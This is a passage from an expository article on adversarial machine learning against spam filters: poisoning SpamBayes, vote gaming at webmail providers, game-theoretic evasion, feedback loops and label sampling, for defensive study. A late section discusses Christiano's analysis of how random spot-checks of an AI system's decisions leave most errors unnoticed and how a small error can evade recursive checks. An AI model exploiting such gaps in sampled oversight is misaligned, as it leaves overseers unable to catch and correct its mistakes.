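| Attack | Ham | Unsure | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Aspell dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |
| Usenet words | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Every possible token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |

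The filter also caught more spam after the attack. With the Usenet words, the share it classified correctly rose from 80% to 99%. An administrator who watched only the amount of spam in people's inboxes would think the filter had improved.

For the focused attack, Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and assumed the attacker could guess each word in them with a fixed probability. They sent 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. They give this as 16% of the original inbox, but it is 6%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently.

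Many of these changes were probably to "unsure". Barreno and colleagues used smaller inboxes, in which about ten attack messages made up 1% of the mail. There, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words moved 65% of the targets to "unsure" and only 5% to "spam". An attacker who knew every word moved 86% to "spam" and the rest to "unsure". Partial knowledge is therefore most useful against victims whose mail program hides unsure messages.

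### Classifying attacks on a learning system

Barreno and colleagues classify attacks by three properties. The first is influence. A causative attack, which we call poisoning, changes the training data, while an exploratory attack, such as evasion, exploits weaknesses in the trained filter without changing it. The second is the kind of violation. An integrity attack gets harmful items past the filter, and an availability attack blocks legitimate ones. The table gives an example of each combination, all from their paper.

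| | Integrity: spam gets through | Availability: ham gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages with the same words as a planned spam campaign, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam with the words of legitimate mail, so that the filter learns to block them |
| Exploratory | Disguise the words in spam, or add innocent ones | Send spam with the victim's address as the sender, so that bounced messages and angry replies bury the victim's real mail |

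For the harmless message at top left, they suggest turning "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" into "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that ignores word order can't tell the two apart.

The remaining property is specificity, or how wide a range of mail an attack is meant to affect. A targeted attack aims at one message or a few, and an indiscriminate attack at a broad range, with many degrees in between. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes is indiscriminate and the focused attack is targeted, but both are causative availability attacks. Spammers who vote that their own mail is legitimate are also attempting a causative attack, but against integrity and with false labels.

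The classification helps in choosing a defence. Hiding the filter's decisions from spammers makes it harder for them to find weaknesses by trial and error, but it doesn't help against a dictionary attack, which requires no information about them. A defence that measures average accuracy works much better against indiscriminate attacks than against targeted ones.

### Rejecting harmful training messages

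Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter trains on it. RONI trains one small filter without the message and another with it, then compares how well the two classify a set of messages with known labels. If the new message makes the results clearly worse, RONI discards it.

In the first experiment, each small filter trained on 20 messages and classified 50 others, and the defence averaged the results of five trials. Every dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these values caught every dictionary message and rejected no ordinary spam.

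Barreno and colleagues repeated the test with small filters trained on 100 messages. RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also rejected 2.8% of ham and 3.1% of ordinary spam. When there was no attack, RONI lowered the share of ham classified correctly from 97% to 95% but raised the share for spam from 80% to 87%. Training took about a hundred times as long with RONI. Barreno and colleagues also warn that RONI might reject the first examples of a new type of spam, because they can look more like ham than like older spam, and the filter would then be slow to learn to catch that type.

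RONI did much worse against focused attacks. It rejected 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words. When the attacker knew all of the words, it rejected 25%, but 66% of the targets were still classified as spam and 13% as unsure. This is because RONI measures the damage to mail that has already arrived, whereas a focused attack targets a future message that may have little in common with that mail.

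An obvious improvement to RONI is to check the effect on the likely target as well. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested ordinary RONI and this target-aware version against targeted poisoning of Drebin, a detector of malicious Android apps. The target-aware version caught more attack examples, but both missed most of those that had little effect on accuracy. An attacker can design examples to have little effect, and the paper concludes that it is hard to choose a threshold that gives adequate protection. Defences that look for outliers have a similar weakness. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) describes one that has trouble detecting less aggressive attacks because the poisoned examples closely resemble real data.

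The attack messages are long, so a simpler defence is to limit the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message. Justin Mason, who had co-written an earlier study of such attacks, suggested this in a post to the SpamBayes mailing list (Mason (2008), *interesting paper*). With a limit of 1,000 tokens, an attacker would need 90 messages to include each of the 90,000 Usenet words once. Including each word 101 times would take about 9,100 messages, almost as many as the whole inbox contained. But the limit wouldn't stop a focused attack, because its messages don't need to be longer than the target message.

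### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues' other defence leaves the attack mail in the training data and changes the thresholds instead. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both ham and spam. If the order of the scores stayed the same, new thresholds could separate ham from spam as well as before.

The defence trains SpamBayes on half of the training data and scores the other half. For any threshold t, it counts the spam with scores below t and the ham with scores above t, and calculates

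g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t).

It sets the lower threshold where g(t) is 0.05 and the upper one where it is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

With these thresholds, SpamBayes never classified ham as spam under a dictionary attack, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. But it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack mail made up only 1% of the inbox, so users would have to sort nearly all the spam themselves. Presumably the attack raised the scores of some ham so much that an upper threshold high enough to protect it was also above the scores of most spam.

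### Was Bayesian poisoning a real threat?

People had argued for years about whether spammers could poison filters of this kind. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, noticed that companies' answers depended on what they sold. Two companies with other kinds of filter said that poisoning worked, while a company with a Bayesian filter said that it had little effect. Paul Graham, whose essay had popularised Bayesian filtering, also said that it had little effect. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, since he worked on POPFile, another Bayesian filter, but he based his answer on published tests.

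He distinguished attacks meant to get spam delivered from attacks meant to make the filter block ham. Most of the evidence was about the first kind, and it gave him good reason to be sceptical. When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He could use remote images to learn which messages had arrived, and so find words that worked, but this took 10,000 messages to a single user, and blocking remote images prevents it. Wittel and Wu had got spam past SpamBayes in 2004 by adding 50 common words, but critics said their test messages had hardly any header information. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a post to the SpamBayes developers' list, also suspected that they had used a poor training method.

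Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack, flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained one made-up word, to dilute the scores of real spam words. It worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable", and called for more research. A few months later, the same magazine, Virus Bulletin, published an attack on his own filter, POPFile. *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) points out that POPFile counts a word each time it occurs in a message, so a spammer can make one innocent word count many times by repeating it.

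Graham-Cumming had only one study of attacks that make a filter block legitimate mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added common English words to spam used for training and testing. According to Graham-Cumming's summary, the share of messages classified as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Stern, Mason and Shepherd proposed, among other remedies, ignoring common words, but the filter would still rely on rare words, which a dictionary attack affects most.

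Nelson and colleagues showed that such an attack can work with few messages, at least in the laboratory. Their results also undermine two of the earlier reasons for confidence. Graham had argued that spammers couldn't guess the words that mark a particular person's legitimate mail, such as terms that person uses at work. A dictionary attack doesn't need to guess them, because it includes every word on the list. Graham-Cumming advised denying spammers feedback and retraining filters regularly. This is sensible against spam padded with innocent words, since retraining teaches the filter to stop trusting those words. But a dictionary attack needs no feedback and does its damage through retraining.

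Graham-Cumming's doubts about practicality have held up better. Mason wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use the attack from the 2004 study. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) still describes attacks of this kind as quite rare in the research literature. Spammers probably have little reason to use a dictionary attack, because it doesn't deliver any advertising by itself, and if it makes users switch off their filter, every other spammer benefits too.

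Someone who wants to stop a particular message has a better motive for poisoning a filter. The computer scientist Ed Felten had already described such an attack on the blog of Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, and Boing Boing (2004) reported on his post that June. He suggested that a spammer could add a chosen word throughout the nonsense text in spam, so that users who marked the messages as spam would teach their filters to block that word.

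In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz tested this kind of attack on election mail. Helios, an online voting system, emails voters the credentials they need to vote. Its messages follow fixed templates, so an attacker can know most of the words in advance. The researchers trained Bogofilter, another open-source spam filter, on ordinary mail and then on 40 attack messages that mixed template words with typical spam words. After each attack message, they checked how the filter classified three genuine messages from each of four elections. In slides on the experiment, Jonker reports that a few attack messages drastically raised the spam scores of the genuine mail.

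The experiment had no human participants. Jonker assumed that victims would mark every attack message as spam, or the filter would do so automatically. He adds that the attack works only if voters don't ask why they never received their invitation. Putting the election's address on a list of trusted senders would protect them. He also suggests that the attack could work on a group of people who share a filter, but testing this would require a field study on real users, which he thinks should not be done for ethical reasons.

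## Spammers who adapt to webmail filters

A webmail service such as Gmail or Yahoo Mail trains its spam filter on reports from millions of users, which gives it far more labels than one person or office could supply. But anyone can open an account, so spammers can send test messages to their own accounts, see which ones reach the inbox, and vote on whether they are spam.

### Pooling millions of users' reports

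No single filter suits users who disagree about what counts as spam, but most users label too few messages to train their own. In *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009) combine a global filter that learns from everybody with a personal filter that learns only from the recipient, adding the two filters' scores for each message. They tested this compromise on data from a large mail service.

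In their example, a user called Barney likes mail that contains the word "viagra", while most people don't. The filter turns each word of a message to Barney into two tokens, here "viagra" and "barney_viagra". Everyone's votes determine the weight of "viagra", which comes to indicate spam. Only Barney's votes are meant to affect the weight of "barney_viagra", which offsets the weight of "viagra" in his mail.

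With 400,000 users and 40 million distinct tokens, the personal filters would need 16 trillion weights, too many to hold in memory. The method avoids this with a hash function, a fixed formula that turns any string of characters into a number between 1 and b. The filter stores only b weights, and each token uses the weight at its number, so some tokens share a weight. A second hash function gives every token a plus or minus sign, so that the effects of these collisions cancel out on average. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, prove that the chance of a large distortion falls exponentially. Since the filter needs no dictionary, it can also start learning a new misspelling such as "viogra" from the first label.

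Attenberg and colleagues trained the filter on ten days of mail and tested it on the next four, 3.2 million messages in all. They compared how much spam each version caught when it misclassified 1% of ham, but did not disclose the absolute error rates. The baseline was a global filter with 2²⁶ weights, more than one per token. Cutting this to 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, made the global filter only 8% worse. With 2²² weights, adding the personal filters left 30% less spam in inboxes than the baseline did. Even users who had labeled nothing benefited, if there were enough weights to keep collisions rare.

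A small example shows why strangers benefit. Suppose that 95 honest accounts each vote once that mail with a certain word is spam (+1), while a spammer's 5 accounts each vote 100 times that it is ham (−1). If we ignore all other words, a global filter that minimises squared error gives the word the average vote, (95 − 500)/595 ≈ −0.68, and lets the mail through. In the combined filter, many sets of weights fit every vote. Gradient descent, the training method that Attenberg and colleagues use, would eventually reach the set with the smallest sum of squares if it started from zero and there were no collisions. The global weight is then

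(95 − 5)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.89,

and the spammer's 500 votes mostly change the mail of the spammer's own accounts. But if the spammer casts the same 500 votes from 500 accounts, the global weight falls to (95 − 500)/596 ≈ −0.68 again. The combined filter in effect counts accounts instead of votes.

To test the filter against malicious users, Attenberg and colleagues gave random labels to the mail of 20% or 40% of the recipients in the 2007 TREC collection. The combined filter still beat the global one if it had enough weights. They argue that random labels are harder to handle than consistently false ones, because a personal filter can learn to reverse a consistent liar's labels. That may be true for the liar's own mail, but random votes are the milder problem for everybody else. The test also didn't include accounts that all voted for the same spam.

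### Rewriting the mail and voting for it

Spammers have tried both to disguise their mail and to corrupt the votes on it. Elie Bursztein of Google has described several attempts against Gmail. *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* (Bursztein, 2016) describes a spammer who looked for bugs in the software that Gmail used to read messages. Because the "@" sign can appear in web links as well as in email addresses, the spammer used it to confuse the software and briefly evade detection. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes another spammer, who noticed that when a message contained the same attachment several times, Gmail displayed only the last copy. This spammer put many reputable web domains in an earlier copy, which the filter read but the recipient never saw.

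False voting needs no such discovery. The spammer sends the mail to real targets and to accounts the spammer controls, then uses those accounts to mark it "not spam". Unlike the attack on SpamBayes, this one falsifies the labels and leaves the text alone. The false votes delay the provider in blocking the spammer's servers. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) call this vote gaming in *Spam or ham*, a study of four months of votes at a large webmail provider. They found that spammers were using bots to vote from hijacked accounts. By clustering accounts, they identified 1.1 million that were probably compromised. They report that their method was nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which look for bots that send spam.

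Bursztein reports at least four large campaigns of false "not spam" votes at Gmail between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried this, but does not say how much spam they got through. Attackers also use feedback to harm others, for example by reporting a competitor's legitimate content as abusive. He advises against penalising anyone based on such reports alone.

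### The spammer's best response

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, model evasion as a game with separate payoffs for the filter and the spammer. In their experiments, the filter gains 1 for each correct decision and loses 1 for each spam message it lets through. Blocking ham costs it 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the version. To maximise its expected payoff, the filter should block a message only if the odds of spam exceed

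(1 + cost of blocking ham) / 2,

which is 5.5 to 1 in the mildest version and 500.5 to 1 in the harshest. The model also allows for the cost of measuring each feature of a message, but for email this is negligible.

The spammer gains 20 for each spam message that gets through and loses some amount for each change to it. A naive Bayes filter adds up the log odds of the words, so the spammer looks for the set of changes that brings the total below the threshold with the smallest loss. If that loss is less than 20, the spammer makes the changes, and otherwise sends the message as it is. Suppose each added word loses the spammer 1 and lowers the log odds by 0.5. A message 4.8 above the threshold needs 10 extra words, so the spammer adds them. A message 12 above needs at least 24, which would lose more than the spammer would gain.

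The filter can reply by working backwards. For each message x′ that arrives, it asks which spam messages the spammer would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P′(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send x′ unchanged. Suppose a message looks innocent because it contains ten linguistics terms. One spam message in 100 million would naturally have this text, compared with one ham message in a million. But if one spam message in 10,000 has the same text without the ten terms, and adding them is the spammer's easiest way to disguise it, the disguised version is 100 times as common among spam as among ham.

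Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages ("ham") from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a ham message was 10.

| Spammer's changes | Ordinary naive Bayes | Filter that expects the changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not tested |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
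| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The added words got every spam message past the ordinary filter, but hardly helped against a filter designed to account for them. In this case, the second filter also blocked no ham, while the ordinary one blocked two messages. Ham with suspicious words is easier for the second filter to recognise because a spammer would have disguised the message. Synonyms remained a problem for both filters. A spammer with a language model can rephrase an entire message for almost nothing. In this game, that lowers the cost of each change and makes more messages worth disguising.

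These results depend on what each side knows. Dalvi and colleagues assume that the provider and the spammer know each other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer knows the filter's exact probabilities. The spammer assumes the filter is an ordinary one, and the filter is designed for a spammer who responds to it optimally. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call the attacker's perfect knowledge unrealistic. They study attackers who have to learn about a filter by probing it, and give efficient methods for doing so when the filter is linear, as naive Bayes is. It may therefore be easier to defend the assumption that spammers know the filter than the assumption that providers know spammers' costs, which are harder to learn. Dalvi and colleagues also assume that nobody has tampered with the training data, which rules out false votes.

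In a longer version of the game, the filter and the spammer keep responding to each other. When the spammer's tactic was adding words, the game never stabilized, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values. Once spam contains certain innocent words, the retrained filter stops counting them as evidence of legitimate mail, so the spammer drops them. After the next round of training, the filter counts them as evidence again, and the spammer brings them back. This is presumably partly because each round's model is trained only on that round's mail, so the filter loses its defense against the trick as soon as the spammer stops using it.

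### A filter that moves first

In the basic game of Dalvi and colleagues, the filter does not account for the spammer at first and adapts later. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) looks for a classifier that accounts for manipulation from the start. One player, Jury, publishes a classifier. The other, Contestant, sees it and may change an input before Jury judges it, but the change can lower Contestant's score. Turning a rejection (−1) into an acceptance (+1) raises that score by 2, so Contestant will accept any loss smaller than 2 to do it. Jury aims to classify the original input correctly.

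They illustrate this with a school that uses the number of books in a household to predict a child's success. The school wants to admit children from homes with more than 50 books, and a book costs 0.1. Parents will buy up to 19 books. If the school requires 50, families with 31 can buy their way in. If it requires 70, only families who started with more than 50 will find it worth paying, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted. But families with 51 to 69 books have to buy more to get the place the school meant to give them. A mail provider that raised its standards in the same way would similarly burden honest senders.

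Jury needs less information than the filter in the earlier game. In the more realistic version, Jury knows the cost of each change but has only labeled examples of the right answers, while Contestant knows the costs and the published classifier. Hardt and colleagues describe early work, including that of Dalvi and colleagues, as zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is always the other's loss. The 2004 game isn't zero-sum, because when the filter blocks ham it loses at least 10 and the spammer gains nothing. Strategic classification still differs from that game because honest people can manipulate their inputs too, and both sides can gain when Jury accepts them.

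The solution is efficient if costs are separable, which means that the cost of changing x into y is max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)) for some functions c₁ and c₂. With books, both functions are the price of the collection. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that for any two inputs, a change in one direction or the other must then be free. This makes sense for books, since throwing them away is free, but less sense for a spammer who could replace a link with a phone number or vice versa, and would probably lose some customers either way. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) therefore considers classifiers that are only locally optimal.

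Hardt and colleagues also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a link is hard for a spammer, because it loses revenue, and that adding words is easy. Their classifier beat a standard support vector machine even with little manipulation and substantial errors in the assumed difficulty of each change. However, the spammers' responses were simulated, so the test can't show how real spammers would react.

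They doubt that a provider can rely on secrecy, because information leaks and outsiders can learn from a classifier's decisions. Bursztein's advice for Gmail is to slow this learning down. Google reveals as little as possible about why it blocked a message, limits how often one account or internet address can test the system, and releases several changes at once so that spammers can't tell which one stopped them. It also combines several kinds of classifier with a reputation system, so a disguised message has to get past all of them.

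### How much of the past to use

Old labels become less useful as spammers change their mail. To handle this change over time, or drift, a filter should rely mostly on recent labels, but that leaves fewer labels to average out people's mistakes.

Suppose a provider estimates what share of a sender's mail is spam from the last w votes. The sampling error is about c/√w, where c is at most 0.5 if the votes are accurate. If the true share changes by Δ with each vote, the oldest vote in the window is out of date by about Δw. As a rough upper estimate, the total error is

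c/√w + Δw.

Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ = c/(2w^(3/2)), so the best window is

w = (c/2Δ)^(2/3).

With c = 0.5 and Δ = 0.0001, this is 2,500^(2/3), or about 184 votes, and the total error is 5.5 percentage points. Correcting for uniform noise at a known rate η raises c to 0.5/(1 − 2η). The table shows the effect of noisier votes and faster drift.

| Noise rate η | Drift per vote Δ | Best window | Error in percentage points |
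|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 184 | 5.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.0001 | 539 | 16 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 40 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 0.001 | 116 | 35 |

A filter needs a longer window of past votes when the votes are noisier, and a shorter one when spammers adapt faster. When votes are very noisy and spammers adapt quickly, no window works well. Pooling votes across users helps because it reduces Δ, the drift per vote. If a service collects 100 times as many votes a day and spam changes at the same daily rate, Δ is 100 times smaller and the smallest achievable error falls by a factor of 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. A personal filter learns from only one user's votes, and the mail may change a great deal between them.

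Real spammers attack in bursts rather than drifting steadily. Bursztein describes huge bursts of bad mail followed by periods of calm, and says it is not uncommon for a day to bring 40 times as many attacks as the day before. A window that suits the calm is too long during a burst, but a shorter window is easier to capture with false votes. If the filter goes by a simple majority, 93 false votes in a row are enough to control a window of 184 votes, while a window of 539 requires 270. Dalvi and colleagues add that methods designed for drift let the data change over time but don't let the change depend on the classifier. Spammers can respond to the classifier, for instance by returning to an old trick once examples of it have dropped out of a short window.

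### Limits on what new accounts can do

A provider can give more weight to reports from accounts whose earlier reports were correct. Cloudmark's *Reputation Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes a commercial service that filtered mail for about 180 million people and aimed to judge a message from the first few reports. According to Cloudmark's *White Papers*, the service weights each report by the reporter's reputation, which it updates based on how often the reporter has correctly identified unwanted content.

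Honest newcomers have no record, so their reports count for less. If a new account's vote has a tenth of the usual weight, the filter needs ten times as many reports to react to a scam aimed mainly at new users. Spammers can avoid this handicap by taking over established accounts or by building a good reputation through accurate reports of other people's spam.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can contribute, or giving each additional report less weight. For instance, if a user's k-th report had a weight of 1/k, 100 reports would have a total weight of about 5.2. The same rule would apply to an honest person who reported 100 spam messages after a holiday. Limits on internet addresses can also affect ordinary users, such as students on a university network that shares one address. Spammers can get around such limits by buying more accounts and addresses, and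 Bursztein considers the widespread use of rate limits a major reason for the black market in both.

Removing suspicious accounts can also harm honest users. Ramachandran and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.17% for their method. If that is the share of honest accounts it wrongly flags, a service with 100 million honest users would flag 170,000 of them.

Providers can also delay using votes until they have checked the votes' source. Bursztein suggests running a newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how much the results change. He also suggests requiring the new filter to classify a curated set of attacks and normal mail correctly before it goes into use. These checks take time, and a burst of spam may be over before honest reports about it take effect. With a filter like that of Attenberg and colleagues, a provider could use newcomers' votes in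 their personal filters at once and keep those votes out of the global filter until it trusts the accounts.

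## Filters that decide which mistakes users can correct

A provider can limit who votes, but the filter determines which messages people can vote on. Few users look in the spam folder, so users rarely correct the filter when it blocks a legitimate message.

In *The War Against Spam*, an account of Google's filtering, Taylor and Fingal (2007) inferred that the filter seldom blocked legitimate mail because users rarely looked for it in their spam folders. This is weak evidence, because people have no reason to look for a message they don't know was sent. When Cormack and Mojdeh forwarded one person's mail to a leading webmail service for nine months in 2008 and 2009, the service blocked 4.2% of the legitimate messages. The figure surprised them, so they checked one month by hand and confirmed that all of the roughly 30 legitimate messages counted as blocked were in the spam folder.

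### A mistake that confirms itself

Suppose a new payment company sends 100 invoices a week, all legitimate. The filter uses its labels so far to estimate what share are spam, and sends the invoices to the spam folder if the estimate is above 50%. When the invoices reach the inbox, users report 5 by mistake, and the filter counts the other 95 as legitimate. When they go to the spam folder, users move 2 to the inbox, and the filter counts the other 98 as spam. The table compares two filters that each start with three labels, only one of which differs.

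| | Two of the first three labels are "spam" | One of the first three labels is "spam" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 67% spam, so it blocks | 33% spam, so it delivers |
| After week 1 | 100 of 103 labels (97.1%) | 6 of 103 labels (5.8%) |
| After week 2 | 198 of 203 labels (97.5%) | 11 of 203 labels (5.4%) |
| After week 3 | 296 of 303 labels (97.7%) | 16 of 303 labels (5.3%) |

The invoices are the same in both columns, and more data only reinforces each filter's initial classification. Most of the harm comes from counting every unrescued message as spam. If the first filter learned only from rescues, it would have two spam labels and three ham labels after a week, and would start delivering the invoices. But that rule is biased in the opposite direction, because users rarely confirm that a message in the spam folder is spam. A few rescues could therefore release a sender whose mail is nearly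 all spam. If nobody opened the folder, the estimate would stay at 67%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a general theory of predictions that change the data they are about, as when a traffic forecast makes drivers take another road. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. A model θ* is stable if

θ* = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ*)} [ℓ(z; θ)],

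where ℓ is the loss on a data point z. In words, a stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A filter that blocks the invoices is stable, and so is one that delivers them. The blocking filter even looks better, since it agrees with 98% of its new labels and the delivering filter agrees with only 95%. A provider that compared the two on their own labels would choose the wrong one.

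Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only slightly to changes in the model. A blocking threshold violates the last condition, because a small change in the estimate, from 49% to 51%, removes every invoice from the inbox and flips nearly all the labels. The theory also covers language models that change what raters approve of.

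### Apple tasting

A filter has to deliver some mail it classifies as spam to escape a bad stable point. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) formalized this problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner inspects apples one at a time and tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but only tasting reveals whether an apple was good. For a spam filter, tasting means delivering the message.

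*Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example, adapted here to email, that shows why the direction of the feedback matters. Suppose that exactly one of countless senders is legitimate. If the filter learned the right label of every message, it could block everything until it wrongly blocked a message from that sender, and then never make another mistake. With apple-tasting feedback, the filter learns the labels of only the messages it delivers, so a filter that blocks everything gets no labels. If instead exactly one sender is a spammer, the filter can deliver everything until the first spam message arrives, so it makes one mistake under either kind of feedback.

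Helmbold and his co-authors showed how to convert an ordinary online learner into one that copes with this feedback. Suppose that with full feedback the ordinary learner delivers at most M₊ spam messages and blocks at most M₋ ham messages. According to Raman and colleagues, the converted learner's expected number of mistakes over T messages is at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

The second term comes from a trade-off. With probability p, the filter delivers a message it would otherwise block. These exceptions let through at most pT spam messages on average. Each error the learner makes about ham blocks about 1/p ham messages before an exception reveals it, for a total of at most M₋/p. The sum pT + M₋/p is smallest at p = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋). With a million messages and M₊ = M₋ = 25, the filter should deliver 0.5% of the mail it would otherwise block, and the bound is 10,025 mistakes, or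 about 1% of all messages. With full feedback, the bound would be 50.

This analysis assumes that the labels are right and that some rule available to the filter is always correct. Helmbold and colleagues left open what happens when labels can be wrong. Raman and colleagues proved that the best achievable regret then grows roughly as √T, with at most an extra factor of √(log T). Regret also grows as √T when the filter gets a label for every message but some labels are wrong. One-sided feedback therefore adds the most mistakes when the labels are good.

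The exceptions can also follow a fixed rule. Chase and Mehalel (2024) gave the first widely applicable learner that works this way, although for some problems such a learner has to make more mistakes than a randomised one.

*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007), by D. Sculley, reports that one-sided feedback can cripple learners such as the perceptron, which changes its weights only after a mistake. If users label correctly, the only mistakes they reveal to such a filter are spam messages it delivered, so every change pushes it towards blocking more. Sculley also found that the apple-tasting conversion may use more labels than a filter needs in practice. Learners that also update after classifications that were only narrowly correct did well without any conversion, probably in part because ham that barely reaches the inbox shifts them back towards delivering mail.

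### Polling a random sample

Microsoft's patent document *Feedback loop for spam prevention* describes a way to get labels for blocked mail without waiting for users to open the spam folder. Microsoft filed the original application in March 2003. The Hotmail poll that supplied the gray-mail data was probably a version of this design.

The provider chooses the voters, for example at random or from people who have volunteered. It then picks some of their incoming mail at random, before any filter has deleted or moved it. The sample can include any mail except what the server refuses because the sending address is on a blacklist. The voter receives a specially marked copy of each chosen message, with buttons for "spam" and "not spam". The original can still go wherever the filter would have sent it, so a voter may receive the same message twice. The provider retrains the filter on the votes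 at regular intervals and gives old votes less weight.

Microsoft argues that complaints alone would mislead the filter even about mail that users can see. When a large newspaper emails its subscribers, a few forget that they signed up and report the mail as spam. Unless the filter also learns that most recipients want this mail, it may block all of it.

The design limits how much of any one person's mail enters the poll, so spammers can't flood it with false votes from their own accounts. The patent's example is one message in ten, but no more than one every two hours. The provider can also restrict voting to paying customers, which makes false votes more expensive.

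A sample needs weights to represent the whole stream. If a message has probability q of entering the poll, its vote should count 1/q times. With q = 10%, for example, each vote counts for ten messages. Each message then counts once on average, because it contributes 1/q with probability q and nothing otherwise.

The patent uses the same reasoning to combine votes with mail from honeypots, which are addresses set up to receive only spam. If there are 10 honeypots and 10 users who vote on a tenth of their mail, the honeypots supply about ten times as much spam as the poll. Ham from the poll should therefore have 10 or 11 times the weight of spam.

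If the provider limits the number of polled messages, the weights should differ between users. Someone who receives 300 messages a day would vote on 30 of them if one in ten were polled, but a limit of one every two hours allows only 12. For this person q is at most 4%, so each vote should have a weight of at least 25. If the provider used a weight of 10 for everybody, the filter would learn too little from people who get a lot of mail.

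Weighting removes the bias but makes the results less certain. If the filter has blocked K legitimate messages, the weighted estimate of K is right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(K(1 − q)/q).

Suppose the filter has blocked 10,000 messages, 100 of them legitimate. A 10% sample gives an estimate of the legitimate messages that averages 100, with a standard deviation of 30. With a 1% sample, the standard deviation is almost 100, and there is a 37% chance that the sample contains none of the legitimate messages. Each vote in the 1% sample also counts for 100 messages, so a single careless click can do a lot of damage.

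Random polling doesn't correct the voters' own errors either. In the same example, a 10% sample of the blocked mail contains about 990 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones. If voters are wrong 5% of the time, they will label about 59 messages as legitimate, and about 50 of those will be spam. If the provider knows the error rate, it can still estimate the number of legitimate messages in the sample as (59 − 50)/0.9 = 10. But it can't tell which of the 59 messages the filter got wrong.

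### Choosing what to check

*Handling adversarial errors*, a 2016 essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, considers an AI system that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions while in use, an arrangement he calls counterfactual oversight. Learning theory may guarantee that the system will make only one mistake before it learns better, but the theory counts only mistakes that lead to feedback. On average, 99 bad decisions go unnoticed before one is checked, so a guarantee of "ten mistakes" allows about 1,000 bad decisions.

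The mistakes made during this wait correspond to the M₋/p term in apple tasting. The wait varies widely around its average, and in about one case in twenty, none of the first 300 bad decisions is checked. Checking more decisions shortens the wait but takes more of people's time.

Christiano's main example shows that random checks can be even less effective when one small error makes the answer to a large question wrong. Someone asks an AI system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, the person asks the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000, and sees whether the three answers are consistent. The person then picks one half at random, splits it again, and continues until a single number is left, which is easy to check by hand. If the system's only error is to count 1 as a prime, its answer to the original question is always wrong. Yet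 all its answers are consistent with each other, and the check reaches 1 only once in 8,000 attempts.

He concludes that people need a way to direct the checks at the cases most likely to be surprising. One proposal, from his post *Active learning for opaque predictors*, starts with several predictors, at least one of which is good, though nobody knows which. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, which refines the idea, describes finding questions on which the predictors disagree and asking a human to answer them. If the good predictor is never wrong and the human answers correctly, every such question eliminates at least one bad predictor. With ten predictors, nine questions are enough, however rare the disagreements are. Finding the questions is difficult, and the method fails if all the predictors share a mistake.

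Spam filters can more easily direct their questions at messages they are unsure about. Sculley (2007), in *Online Active Learning Methods for Fast Label-Efficient Spam Filtering*, tested a rule that asks the user for a label with probability

b / (b + |p|),

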